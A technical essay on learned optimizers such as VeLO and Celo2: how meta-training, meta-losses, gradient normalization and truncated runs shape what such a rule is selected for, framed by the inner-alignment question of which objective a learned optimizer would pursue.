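# Which objective a learned optimizer would be pursuing if it pursues anything

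## What a learned optimizer is and what the question asks

A learned optimizer is a neural network that trains other neural networks. Engineers usually train networks with a hand-written update rule, such as gradient descent or Adam. A learned optimizer replaces that rule. It takes in gradients and other statistics from the network being trained and outputs a change to each of that network's weights. The learned optimizer's own weights are set earlier by meta-training, which adjusts them according to how well its training runs turn out. This gives at least two candidate objectives, the score used in meta-training and the loss of the network currently being trained. Some learned optimizers also receive a running indication of how training is going, which is a third candidate. The question is which of these a learned optimizer would be pursuing, if it pursues anything.

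### The two loops

A network's weights φ are a long list of numbers, and its loss ℓ(φ) measures how badly it does on a set of examples. The gradient ∇ℓ(φ) gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

φₜ₊₁ = φₜ − α ∇ℓₜ(φₜ)

In this formula, t is the step number, ℓₜ is the loss on the small batch of examples drawn at step t, and α is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Only the learning rate has to be chosen by someone.

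Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, rewrite the subtracted term as a function U(g; α) = αg, where g is the gradient, and then put a neural network in its place:

φₜ₊₁ = φₜ − U(g, …; θ)

The dots stand for any further inputs, and θ stands for the weights of the update rule. Many other papers swap these two letters. The inner loop repeats this line N times, going from random starting weights φ₀ to final weights φ_N. It changes φ but not θ.

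The outer loop changes θ. It draws a task, meaning an architecture, a dataset and a loss function, runs the inner loop on it, and computes a meta-loss L(θ) from the result, usually the average or the final task loss. Then it moves θ in whatever direction seems likely to lower that score over many such draws. In its simplest form, with β as the outer step size, the line reads:

θ ← θ − β × (an estimate of ∇L(θ))

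The gradient of L is hard to estimate because L depends on θ through thousands of successive steps. Metz and colleagues use evolution strategies, which needs no derivatives of the training run. It adds small random perturbations εᵢ of scale σ to θ and runs training with each of the k perturbed rules. It then averages the perturbations in proportion to their scores, giving the estimate (1/kσ²) Σ L(θ + εᵢ) εᵢ, which uses only the score from each training run.

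A small example shows both loops. Suppose the trained network has one weight, starting at φ = 1, with loss ½aφ², and the rule is U(g; θ) = θg, where θ is a single number. Meta-training draws a flat task (a = 1) and a steep one (a = 3) equally often and allows one step on each. That step leaves the weight at 1 − aθ, and the average final loss is lowest at θ = 5/14, or about 0.36. With θ fixed at that value, the rule removes 99.5% of the loss on the steep task but only 59% on the flat one, where θ = 1 would have removed all of it. In a run on the flat task, the gradient comes only from that task's loss, but the step length also depends on the steep task, because meta-training chose θ to minimize the average final loss over both.

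### One step of VeLO

VeLO, short for "versatile learned optimizer", is the best-known rule of this kind. As in ordinary training, a batch of examples first passes through the network being trained, and backpropagation computes a gradient for every weight. VeLO then updates its running averages, including those of the gradient over three time scales and of the squared gradient.

The upper level of the rule is an LSTM (a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next) with 512 hidden units. Each weight tensor, the array that holds one layer's weights or biases, has its own copy of the LSTM. The copy receives summary statistics for its tensor rather than individual gradients, along with the fraction of the run completed and some features computed from the recent training loss. A pooling operation passes information between the copies. Each copy outputs a list of mixing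 coefficients and a number that scales the step for its whole tensor.

Those coefficients blend a stored bank of small weight matrices into one tiny network, with two hidden layers of four units each. VeLO applies this network separately to every weight in the tensor. From the weight's gradient statistics, the network computes a direction and a magnitude, which VeLO combines with the LSTM's scaling number and the size of the tensor to set the weight's change. Using two levels saves computation, because work at the lower level grows with the number of weights, which may be hundreds of millions, while work at the upper level grows only with the number of tensors. Anything as elaborate as a stored objective would have to be in the upper level, since layers of four units leave little room for one.

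Within a run, VeLO carries the running averages, the step count and the LSTM's memory from each step to the next, and it normally resets them for a new run. The LSTM's weights and the bank of small matrices belong to θ and stay frozen after meta-training. The code for a later rule, from *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026), takes in θ once, when the user builds the optimizer, but takes in and returns the state at every step.

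A frozen rule can still behave very differently at different points in a run. VeLO's mixing coefficients depend on its inputs and memory, so the tiny network that updates a given weight at step 10 may differ from the one that updates it at step 10,000. Metz and colleagues found that VeLO's steps grow quickly early in a run and shrink gradually afterwards, a schedule they had not programmed. But nothing that happens in a deployed run changes θ, so VeLO will apply the same θ to the next network even if it ruined the previous one.

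### From simple formulas to cheap learned rules

The idea is older than deep learning. *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize* (Wichrowska, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2017) traces it to papers by Bengio and colleagues from 1990, 1992 and 1995, which presented ways of learning simple local update formulas that didn't use backpropagation. *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) introduced the modern form. Its rule was a small LSTM, applied to each weight separately, with the gradient as its only outside input. The rule beat Adam and other standard optimizers with tuned learning rates on problems like those in its meta-training, but failed when the network being trained used a different activation function. Wichrowska and colleagues arranged recurrent networks in a hierarchy and got a rule that could train large image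 classifiers for thousands of steps, although its meta-training had included no neural networks.

VeLO (2022) was an attempt to improve learned optimizers by scaling up meta-training. Its meta-training took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's AI chip) and covered a wide range of small tasks, each run to completion. Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, called it the largest attempt yet at a general-purpose learned optimizer. VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 tasks in a benchmark, but it fell behind on models above roughly 500 million parameters and on runs approaching 200,000 steps.

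Since then, the compute needed for meta-training has fallen sharply. *Learning Versatile Optimizers on a Compute Diet* (Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) introduced Celo, which needed 24 GPU-hours and outperformed VeLO on a varied set of unfamiliar tasks. Celo2 needed 4.5 GPU-hours and trains a language model of 1.3 billion parameters stably, though its user has to set the learning rate. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) describes a method built on Celo2 that beat well-tuned AdamW, a standard variant of Adam, with under seven GPU-hours of meta-training. The rule in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026) has 37,389 parameters and took 0.87 GPU-hours to meta-train. A researcher can now meta-train one architecture several times under different meta-losses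 and compare the results, which was hardly practical at VeLO's scale.

### The three candidates

- The meta-loss, L(θ), is the score averaged over the whole distribution of meta-training tasks. For VeLO that means the training loss at the end of complete runs. The case for it is that θ has the values it has because they lowered this score, and that it accounts for behaviour, such as the shrinking of steps late in a run, which the current gradient does not explain.
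- The task loss, ℓ(φ), is the loss of the one network now in training, whether or not anything like it occurred in meta-training. The case for it is that the gradients reaching the rule are gradients of this loss. Replace it with another loss and the trained network's weights move somewhere else, with θ unchanged.
- The progress signal is an input that tracks how the run is going. VeLO has several, with values near −1 while the loss is falling and near +1 while it is diverging. On this view the target is the reading itself and not the loss behind it. The case for it is that the reading is the nearest thing to a running score that VeLO's internal networks receive.

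Some rules have only two of these. The LSTM of Andrychowicz and colleagues has no separate progress signal, and Moudgil and colleagues left training-progress features out of Celo2's inputs.

Ordinary performance does little to distinguish the candidate objectives, because in a typical meta-training run, a rule that lowers the task loss also improves its meta-loss and pushes the progress readings towards −1. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives a simple example of this difficulty, in which an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. Its record in those mazes cannot show whether it heads for doors or for red things. Telling the two apart requires a maze with blue doors. The equivalent for a learned optimizer is a run in which the meta-loss, the task loss and the progress signal would be improved by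 different updates.

### "If it pursues anything"

The word "optimizer" describes a learned optimizer's job, and none of this shows that it has a goal. Hubinger and colleagues separate a system's purpose, the job its training or designer shaped it for, from its goal, what the system itself is working towards, adding the proviso "if it optimizes for anything at all". In their usage, a system is an optimizer only when it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. They also set aside rules like VeLO, whose assigned task is optimization, because they are concerned with optimization that arises inside a model as a means to some other task.

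It is unclear whether a frozen update rule meets that standard. The training loop as a whole searches for a setting of φ with a low task loss, but the loss function and the backpropagation that supply the scores are outside the rule. It is hard to tell from the behaviour of VeLO's LSTM whether it does any searching of its own, and Metz and colleagues list reverse-engineering its techniques among their open questions.

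We can ask which objective a learned optimizer would be pursuing without first deciding whether it pursues anything. Few people think that a thermostat wants anything, but it still makes sense to ask whether it regulates the temperature of the room or of its own sensor, and holding a candle under the sensor would settle that. Another possible answer is that it keeps houses comfortable, since the manufacturer chose the design for that purpose. These three answers correspond fairly closely to the task loss, the progress signal and the meta-loss, respectively, and a person can argue for any of them while denying that the thermostat is an agent. Similarly, one can look up which score shaped θ, examine what the rule computes, or alter its inputs and watch the updates change, without deciding whether the learned optimizer is an agent. For the same reason, a conclusion such as "VeLO would be pursuing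 the final loss, if anything" is no evidence that VeLO pursues anything.

There are three main competing accounts of what would make one candidate the right answer. On the selection-history account, the target is what the rule's ancestors were selected for achieving. On the representation account, it is the objective encoded and used inside the rule, so a rule that encodes no objective has no target. On the counterfactual account, it is whatever the system would change its behaviour to keep achieving. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) takes the counterfactual approach, defining agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. Whether a system meets this definition depends on where one draws its boundary. A thermostat or a frozen policy generally fails the test alone but passes it when the system includes the process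 that created it.

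## What the meta-loss measures

The two usual meta-losses are the average of the task loss over a run and its value at the end. For a run of N steps on one task, the formulas are:

average loss = (1/N) Σₜ ℓₜ(φₜ)

final loss = ℓ_N(φ_N)

### Average loss and final loss

The two formulas weight early progress differently. Let dₛ be the amount by which step s lowers the loss, and ignore the noise between batches. The final loss is then the starting loss minus the sum of all the dₛ, so an improvement counts in full whenever it happens. The average loss is the starting loss minus the sum of dₛ(N − s + 1)/N. In a run of N = 1,000 steps, an improvement therefore counts in full towards the average at step 1, for half at step 501, and for a thousandth at the last step.

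Two rules can rank differently depending on whether the meta-loss is the average loss over the run or the final loss. Suppose the loss starts at 1. Rule A lowers it to 0.5 almost at once and gets no further, while rule B leaves it at 1 for nine-tenths of the run and then lowers it to 0.1. Rule A has the better average (0.5 against 0.91), and rule B has the better final loss.

In 2016, Andrychowicz and colleagues defined a good optimizer as one with a low expected final loss, but they trained theirs on the sum of the losses at every step. Scoring only the last step would have given backpropagation nothing to learn from in the earlier part of a run. Even in this early case, the score that shaped the rule was a substitute for the one its developers had in mind. Averaging the loss over a run is still more common than using only the final loss. *Celo* (2025) and *Celo2* both use the mean training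 loss, while *GradMetaNet* (2025) uses the training loss at the end of the run, after 2,000 steps for image classifiers and 5,000 for a language model.

Metz and colleagues also chose the final training loss for VeLO, because they found that it produced optimizers that reached lower losses than those trained on the average loss, and because they believed that users most often care about the final loss. They computed it on extra batches of training data after the last step, so an optimizer gained nothing from a lucky last batch. They warn that with this objective the loss may level off for a while in the middle of a run or, in extreme cases, rise. Moudgil and colleagues saw unusual changes in the size of the weights and updates when VeLO trained an image classifier, which they attribute to its final-loss objective.

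A rule meta-trained on average loss can still reach a low final loss. In the same 50,000-step experiment, Celo2 reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the meta-loss, because the rules also have different architectures, and Celo2's users supplied a tuned learning rate that shrank towards the end of the run, while VeLO had to set its own schedule.

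Measuring the final loss requires a complete training run. Metz and colleagues trained every network to completion for each estimate of the meta-gradient. This takes much more computing than learning from pieces of runs, but using pieces can bias what the rule learns. Complete runs also made it simple to score the end of training and reduced the traffic between thousands of machines.

### Evolution strategies and the smoothed score

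For VeLO, Metz and colleagues used evolution strategies in a paired form: each random perturbation ε gives two altered rules, θ + ε and θ − ε, and each rule trains its own network. Both networks start from the same weights and see the same batches, so most of the difference in their final losses comes from the rules and not from luck. Each pair gives the estimate:

[L(θ + ε) − L(θ − ε)] ε / 2σ²

On average, this estimate equals the gradient of a smoothed score, L_σ(θ) = E[L(θ + ε)], which is the mean score of rules sampled near θ. The smoothing is deliberate, because the raw score is hard to use. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018) showed why in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, using a one-weight network whose loss, (w − 4)(w − 3)w², has two valleys. They started the weight at −1.2 and varied only the optimizer's momentum. With low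 momentum the weight settled in the nearer valley, and with slightly more it crossed to the deeper one. In long runs, the final loss therefore jumped at certain momentum values, where its gradient was enormous. A smoothed score has a usable gradient even where the raw score jumps, as *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) points out.

Smoothing also changes which rule wins. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning language-model agents, derives the size of the change for small σ:

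L_σ(θ) ≈ L(θ) + (σ²/2) tr ∇²L(θ)

The last term adds up the curvature of the score along every coordinate of θ. Consider two rules, each with a single weight, and σ = 0.01. The first is at the bottom of a narrow valley, with a raw score of 0.10 and a curvature of 4,000, so its smoothed score is 0.30. The second is at the bottom of a broad valley, with a raw score of 0.15 and a curvature of 100, so its smoothed score is 0.155. Meta-training on the smoothed score favors the second rule, although the first does better without perturbation. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017) describes experiments in which evolution strategies moved towards regions that were more robust in this way than those reached by methods that improve a single point.

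The score used to train VeLO was the final loss achieved by altered copies of it. The unaltered θ, the version people download, ran only in evaluations.

### What the average runs over

One run on one task gives one final loss. The meta-loss is the expected value of that number, and for VeLO Metz and colleagues list six things over which the expectation runs:

- the kind of task, including the architecture and the dataset;
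- settings that can vary between otherwise identical tasks;
- the starting weights of the trained network;
- chance events during training, such as the choice of batches;
- the length of the run;
- the data used to compute the final loss.

The developers widened the range of tasks by randomly modifying some of them: they rescaled weights, shrank batches, lowered the numerical precision, and sometimes delayed the gradients by up to eight steps. They also used estimated run times to sample quick tasks more often than slow ones. The central machine discarded meta-gradients that came from too old a version of θ, which mostly affected slow tasks. A task's weight in VeLO's average therefore partly reflects how long it takes to run rather than how much the developers wanted VeLO to be good at it.

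Run lengths came from a log-uniform distribution, at first between 200 and 20,000 steps, so a run was as likely to last between 200 and 2,000 steps as between 2,000 and 20,000. The developers later raised the maximum to 200,000, after which about a third of the runs would have been longer than 20,000 steps. Those runs would have contained about nine-tenths of all the steps, but each still supplied only one final loss.

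### Why VeLO has no exact meta-loss

Losses on different tasks come in different units. A classifier that guesses among ten classes has a loss of about 2.3, while an image-reconstruction network may have a loss of a few hundredths. If meta-training added up the gradients, tasks with large losses would dominate. Metz and colleagues prevented this by scaling each task's meta-gradient to length one before averaging.

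Suppose θ is a single number, and three tasks have slopes of +10, −0.1 and −0.1. A positive slope means that raising θ makes the final loss worse. The plain sum is +9.8, so gradient descent lowers θ. After scaling, the slopes are +1, −1 and −1, their sum is −1, and gradient descent raises θ. Scaling makes each task count equally, however steep its slope. That may be sensible, because the steepness depends on the units of the loss. If we measured the first task's loss in units a thousand times larger, its slope would be 0.01 and the plain sum would also be negative, at −0.19, while the scaled sum would still be −1.

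Scaling can be harmful when the estimates are noisy. If the same numbers were three noisy estimates for one task instead of estimates for three tasks, the average slope would be about +3.3, so θ should fall, but the scaled estimates would still push it up. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that when the meta-loss is noisy, their method can take steps that don't lower it.

They also say that scaling costs them a well-defined meta-objective. This is a stronger statement than that the tasks have unusual weights, and it takes at least two dimensions to see why. Let x and y be two weights of the update rule, and let one task's score be L = x²/2 + y². Its gradient is (x, 2y), which after scaling becomes:

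(u, v) = (x, 2y) / √(x² + 4y²)

For this to be the gradient of some other smooth function, ∂v/∂x would have to equal ∂u/∂y, because the order in which one differentiates a function makes no difference. The gap between the two is the curl:

∂v/∂x − ∂u/∂y = 2xy / (x² + 4y²)^(3/2)

This is zero only on the axes. At (1, 1) it is about 0.18. We can also see the problem by adding up the slope anticlockwise around the square with corners at (1, 1) and (2, 2). For any genuine score the total would be zero, since the path ends at the rule where it began, but here it is about 0.12.

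Scaling the gradient does little harm with only one task, because the scaled gradient still points straight uphill on L. When meta-training combines thousands of tasks, however, it does not in general descend any function of θ. Each task has a well-defined final loss, and there are many ways to average those losses, but none of the averages is exactly the objective VeLO was trained on.

Other methods avoid this. In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, the project that preceded VeLO, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) kept a single score by rescaling the losses, using the initial loss and the best loss of a baseline optimizer. VeLO's developers tried rescaling the losses by hand to lie between −10 and 10, but meta-training went worse. They used the rescaled losses only to monitor progress, and their published curves show these because there is no exact meta-loss to plot.

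### The developers' part in selection

VeLO's meta-training lasted about four weeks, and its developers adjusted the job while it was running. Metz and colleagues divide it into four phases:

1. The first phase used the smallest tasks and took about 17 days. Each update to θ pooled results from 131,072 task runs.
2. The developers then moved to medium-sized tasks, because evaluations had begun to show that the rule was overfitting to its meta-training tasks. They also cut the batch to 40,960.
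3. When training began to diverge on some evaluation tasks, they went back to an earlier version of θ and doubled the batch to 81,920.
4. Finally, they found that the rule did badly on long runs. They raised the maximum length from 20,000 to 200,000 steps and brought in larger tasks.

They describe the process as fairly ad hoc and hard to replicate, and they had the resources for only one full-scale attempt. To guide it, they watched results on 67 quick evaluation tasks, often looking at the 10th percentile of performance, near the bottom of the range. Decent results on every task mattered more to them than very fast training on a few. An average could favour a rule that did very well on most tasks and failed on the rest.

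The return to an earlier version in phase 3 is the best case for counting the developers' aims as part of what selected the rule. The developers compared versions of θ, rejected one line of descent and continued from another because of a result on evaluation tasks that is not part of the meta-loss. Changing the tasks or the run lengths affected selection indirectly, by altering the score used to choose between versions of θ afterwards.

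Counting decisions understates the developers' influence on VeLO. They made only a handful, while meta-training made a vast number of small updates, all based on final losses, but a single rollback discards every update since the checkpoint. A better test is to count an aim only where it led to one θ rather than another. The aim of performing well on the worst tasks passes this test, but a general hope that people would adopt VeLO passes only where it affected how the developers read the evaluation results. On this view, VeLO's selection history includes the final losses, weighted in a way that no single formula captures, and a weaker, occasional filter for reliability.

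Researchers sometimes choose among trained optimizers using the same loss the optimizers were trained on, which adds no new criterion. In the experiments in *Using learned optimizers to make models robust to input noise* (2019), some random seeds failed to converge, so the researchers ran three or four and kept the one with the best meta-training loss. By contrast, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained their optimizer on losses summed over the run but picked the best version by its final validation loss.

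### When the meta-loss and the task loss agree

Leave aside the problem with scaling, and write the meta-loss as a weighted average of final task losses:

L(θ) = Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(θ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of task i and Lᵢ(θ) is the final loss when the rule θ trains a network on it. No rule can bring this average below Σᵢ pᵢ min Lᵢ, its value when every task ends with its lowest attainable loss. A rule with unlimited capacity, whose inputs identify the task, can do whatever is best for each task and so reach this limit. Any rule that reaches it must minimize the final loss on every task that has a non-zero probability.

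For such a rule, the same behaviour minimises both the meta-loss and the final task loss. The weights pᵢ make no difference either, as long as none is zero, because there are no trade-offs between tasks. Scaling the gradients would not change which rule is ideal.

VeLO is some way from this ideal. On more than 85% of the 83 benchmark tasks, it beat a version of Adam tuned with 1,000 trials, so a lower final loss was clearly possible on some of the others. The two objectives can differ in four ways.

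**Limited capacity.** The one-weight example from the previous section has a flat task (a = 1) and a steep one (a = 3), both starting at φ = 1. If a rule can only multiply the gradient by a constant, the constant that gives the lowest average loss is best for neither task. A rule that can compute any function of the gradient can take a step of length 1 whether the gradient is 1 or 3, which removes all the loss in both tasks.

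If the steep task instead starts at φ = 1/3, both tasks begin with a gradient of 1. A rule that receives only the gradient cannot tell them apart, so it must take the same first step in both, however large its capacity. The flat task needs a step of 1 and the steep one a step of 1/3. If the run has only one step, a step of 1/2 gives the lowest average final loss, leaving a quarter of the initial loss on each task. If there is a second step, the next gradient will be +1/2 on the flat task and −1/2 on the steep one, so the rule can identify the task and finish both at zero loss. When the score is the final loss, any nonzero first step works equally well, because it only has to make the two gradients differ. When the score is the average loss over the run, the first step should still be 1/2.

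The final loss depends on when the run ends, and a user may stop at a different point from the one the rule is set up for. VeLO takes the planned number of steps as an input, so the same rule and task loss can lead to different training depending on the number declared. Rezk and colleagues gave it either the full number of steps that fitted their time budget or 75% of that number. VeLO reached the target training loss in time only with the shorter setting on an advertising dataset, and only with the longer one on a chemistry dataset.

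Meta-training can score a rule on something other than the loss whose gradients the rule receives. For example, the meta-loss in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* adds up normalized changes in held-out loss after every update. The meta-loss can also change during meta-training. Huang and colleagues use (1 − α) × imitation loss + α × task loss, with α rising from 0 to 1. At the start, the score depends on how closely the rule matches the direction and length of the updates that an established optimizer such as AdamW would make, not on how far the loss falls. By the end, only the task loss counts. Identifying a single meta-loss for that rule therefore requires choosing a point in meta-training or combining the whole sequence.

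### What a frozen rule can affect

The meta-loss and the task loss are also hard to separate by watching a finished rule because L(θ) depends only on θ and the distribution of tasks. Once θ is frozen, nothing the rule does in a run can change L(θ). A good result on one network is one more sample of the losses that L(θ) averages, if the task belongs to the distribution at all, and it doesn't change the other terms in that average.

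During meta-training, the result of each run could change θ and so affect later runs. In a deployed run, θ is frozen, and the rule's updates can improve only the final loss of the one network being trained. If a frozen rule pursued a low average loss over all tasks, making the present network worse would not help, because its updates can't affect the other networks. The best it could do would be to minimize the expected final loss on the present task, given its inputs and the mix of tasks in meta-training. A rule that pursued only the present task's final loss, with the same information and the same expectations about tasks, would choose the same updates.

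Meta-training produced the compromise in the limited-capacity example when it set θ. The rule's step is too short for the flat task because the same θ also had to suit the steep one. During the run on the flat task, the rule multiplies the gradient by a fixed number, which does not help the steep task, so the example is not a counterexample.

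## How truncated runs change what is selected

Researchers use "truncation" for two ways of reducing the computation that meta-training needs. The first is to stop each run early, which changes the score. Developers may want a rule that can train a network for 100,000 steps but score it on runs of only 1,000. The second is to estimate the meta-gradient from segments of a longer run. Meta-training takes perhaps 50 steps at a time, adjusts θ according to the losses in that segment, and treats the trained network's weights at the start of the segment as fixed. This keeps the score the same but can distort the estimate of its gradient. Some methods do both. VeLO's meta-training did neither, because it ran every task to completion.

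### Why developers truncate

A complete run gives only one estimate of the meta-gradient. If the developers cut a 10,000-step run into 50-step segments, they can update θ 200 times with about the same amount of computing. Backpropagation through a run also stores the state of the network being trained at every step, so its memory use grows with the length of the run. Evolution strategies avoid this storage but still give no estimate until the run ends.

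Long runs also make the meta-gradient unstable. In *Understanding and correcting pathologies*, Metz and colleagues derive the effect for the simplest possible rule, gradient descent with a learning rate α. After T steps, the slope of the final loss with respect to α is:

dℓ(φ_T)/dα = −g_T · Σᵢ [ Πⱼ (I − αHⱼ) ] gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient at step i, Hⱼ is the matrix of second derivatives at step j, and the product has one factor for each step between i and the end. In a direction with curvature h, each factor is 1 − αh. If h is −1, as on the crest of a hill, and α is 0.01, the factor is 1.01. A thousand of these factors multiply to about 21,000, and ten thousand to about 10⁴³.

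In a more realistic example from the same paper, a small network was trained with Adam at 100 learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, with all randomness held fixed. The runs stayed close together at first, but within 40 steps the networks were drastically different. Short segments keep the meta-gradient from exploding because each product in it has only a few factors.

### Runs that stop early

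The standard account of what goes wrong when runs are too short is *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018). It studies a bowl-shaped loss with a different curvature h in each direction. At every step, gradient descent receives the gradient of a copy of the bowl whose lowest point has moved at random, with variance σ², to imitate the noise from small batches of data.

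In one direction, let φ be the distance from the true minimum and c the random displacement. The gradient is h(φ − c), so a step of gradient descent takes φ to (1 − αh)φ + αhc. Squaring this and averaging over the noise gives the rule for A, the expected squared error:

A → (1 − αh)²A + α²h²σ²

The first term is the old error, which shrinks as long as α is not too large. The second is new error from the noise. The expected loss is half the sum of hA over all directions, plus a constant that no rule can reduce.

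Two directions are enough to show the problem. Let the steep direction have h = 1 and A = 0.01, let the flat one have h = 0.01 and A = 100, and let σ² = 1 in both. The loss starts at 0.505, of which 0.5 comes from the flat direction. The best learning rate for a single step is:

α = Σh²A / Σh³(A + σ²) = 0.02 / 1.0101 ≈ 0.0198

The table compares this rate, rounded to 0.02, with some alternatives.

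| Learning rate | Loss after 1 step | Loss after 1,000 steps | Steep part | Flat part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 throughout | 0.505 | 0.340 | 0.005 | 0.335 |
| 0.175 throughout | 0.517 | 0.063 | 0.048 | 0.015 |
| 0.2 throughout | 0.521 | 0.065 | 0.056 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 for 900 steps, then 0.02 | 0.521 | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.013 |

A rate of 0.2 makes the first step worse because it immediately adds noise in the steep direction, where there was little error to remove. It makes faster progress in the flat direction, but this advantage takes hundreds of steps to add up. The rate of 0.02 is ahead for the first 29 steps and behind from the 30th onwards. Selecting between these two constant rates by final loss in meta-training would therefore favor 0.02 for any run shorter than 30 steps. For 1,000 steps, the best constant rate is about 0.175, but starting with a high rate and lowering it late does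 much better.

Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in a problem with 1,000 directions. They compared a schedule fitted to the loss at step 250 with one that chose the best learning rate and momentum for each successive step. The schedule fitted to step 250 ended with an expected loss of 4.25, while the step-by-step schedule ended with 63.86. The bias occurs only when there is noise and the curvatures are unequal. When they removed the noise, the step-by-step schedule matched the one fitted to step 250. They also proved that the step-by-step choice is optimal for plain gradient descent when all directions have the same curvature and noise.

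They then fitted learning-rate schedules for a small network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. The schedule fitted to 100 steps gave faster progress at first, but by step 20,000 its training loss was more than a thousand times that of the schedule fitted to 20,000 steps. The difference in classification error was less drastic.

These experiments tuned learning rates and momentum, not neural update rules. Wu and colleagues argue that the problem also applies to neural rules, since a rule with no explicit learning rate can still have a schedule built into it. Adagrad, a hand-written optimizer, shrinks its steps over time because it divides by a growing sum of squared gradients. A neural rule could learn to shrink its steps in a similar way if training on short runs favored this.

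### Segments of a longer run

Segments can cause the same mistake even when together they cover the whole run. In the two-direction example, with a rate of 0.02 and 1,000 steps, the slope of the final loss with respect to α is about −6.4, so a higher rate would be better. Suppose the run is cut into one-step segments. The slope for each segment measures how a change in α would affect the loss after that step alone, and it treats the squared errors at the start of the step as fixed. These 1,000 slopes sum to about +1.9, which would lead meta-training to lower the rate.

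The sum has the wrong sign because each segment takes its starting errors as fixed. A higher rate at step 1 leaves less error in the flat direction for all later steps. The sum omits that benefit for every segment after the first, but includes the noise that a higher rate immediately adds in every segment. Meta-training that followed these sums would settle near a rate of 0.017, where the loss after 1,000 steps is 0.36.

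Metz and colleagues found this when they meta-trained Adam's learning rate for a small two-layer network on MNIST, starting from 0.001, which was already close to the best value. Every experiment used runs of 10,000 steps, and only the segment length varied. Meta-training lowered the learning rate and worsened the meta-loss with short segments, but raised the rate and improved the meta-loss with segments of 1,000 or 10,000 steps. The sum of the short-segment gradients was anti-correlated with the true gradient, so adding more segments of the same length would not have helped. Early segments favored a much higher rate and later ones a slightly lower rate, and the summed gradient depended on the balance between them.

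To fix this, they gradually lengthened the segments from 50 steps to 10,000 and smoothed the meta-loss to keep its gradient under control. When they instead fixed the length at 10 or 100 steps for a neural update rule, meta-training converged poorly. At 1,000 steps, the results varied widely between attempts.

An earlier learned optimizer also shows that a long run does not guarantee useful information about late training. Wichrowska and colleagues drew run lengths from a heavy-tailed distribution to prepare their optimizer for long runs. Their settings imply runs averaging nearly 13,000 steps, split into segments of about 250. Yet when the optimizer trained large image classifiers, it stopped making effective progress after 10,000 to 20,000 steps. Segment bias may have contributed. Another possible reason is that the meta-training problems were so small that the optimizer often solved them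 almost exactly early in a run, so the score gave little information about later steps. In a later version, the developers added noise to the trained weights at every step so that there would still be something to optimize.

### How persistent evolution strategies remove the bias

When evolution strategies work on segments in the ordinary way, all the altered copies of the rule start each segment with the same trained network. Each copy trains that network for a few steps, and the method compares the losses and discards the resulting networks. The comparison therefore measures only the effect of a change in θ within one segment.

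Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, let each copy keep its own network for the whole run. At the start of segment t, the copy draws a fresh random perturbation εₜ of θ. The method adds this to the copy's earlier perturbations and multiplies the total by the loss in that segment:

estimateₜ = (1/σ²)(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₜ) Lₜ

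In this formula σ is the size of the perturbations and Lₜ is the loss in segment t. If a perturbation in the first segment improved the network, the copy keeps that improvement, which affects every later loss. The total still includes the first perturbation, so the estimate includes its effect on those losses. Averaging the estimates over many copies and adding them up over the run gives the gradient of the whole run's score, apart from the smoothing that evolution strategies always introduce. In the two-direction example, the method would recover a slope close to −6.4 from one-step segments.

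Vicol and colleagues tested the method on a learned optimizer that trained a small image classifier for 1,000 steps, in segments of only four steps. Their method reached lower average losses than ordinary truncated evolution strategies and gave more consistent results from different starting values of θ. They also repeated the MNIST schedule problem with 5,000-step runs and segments of 10 or 100 steps. Ordinary truncated evolution strategies settled on a poor schedule, while their method found the right one.

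The method's estimates can become noisier as the number of segments grows. Meta-training also changes θ during a run, so the network in a late segment was partly trained by older versions of the rule. Smaller changes to θ reduce this mismatch, but only using a complete run for each update would eliminate it.

Persistent evolution strategies do not lengthen the horizon, however. The sum ends with the last segment of the run, so a run of 1,000 steps gives an unbiased gradient for the 1,000-step score and no information about later steps. On the two-direction problem with a run of one step, the method would select a rate of 0.0198, which is correct for the one-step score but poor for a long run. This limit is easy to miss because Vicol and colleagues use "short horizon bias" as another name for the error from splitting a run into segments.

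### Short runs in 2026

Celo2 shows how the two kinds of truncation can be separated. Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained it with persistent evolution strategies in 50-step segments, on runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. Its comparison with VeLO lasted 50,000 steps, 25 times as long as the longest meta-training run. Short-horizon bias was less likely to do harm there because Celo2 rescales each update to a standard size and leaves the learning rate to the user. In most of their tests, the researchers tried seven learning rates and reported the one with the best final performance. They say that its predecessor Celo, which learned its own schedule, failed to generalize to large tasks.

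Huang and colleagues argued in July 2026 that meta-training is still biased toward short runs. They also use persistent evolution strategies, so their complaint is about how computation is divided between early and late steps. Most methods start every run from a freshly initialized network and draw the run's length from a distribution that favors short runs. If the length is log-uniform between 100 and 2,000 steps, every run passes through step 50, but only 23% reach step 1,000. Meta-training therefore keeps spending computation on early steps that the rule already handles, and spends little on the later steps, where the rule is more likely to fail.

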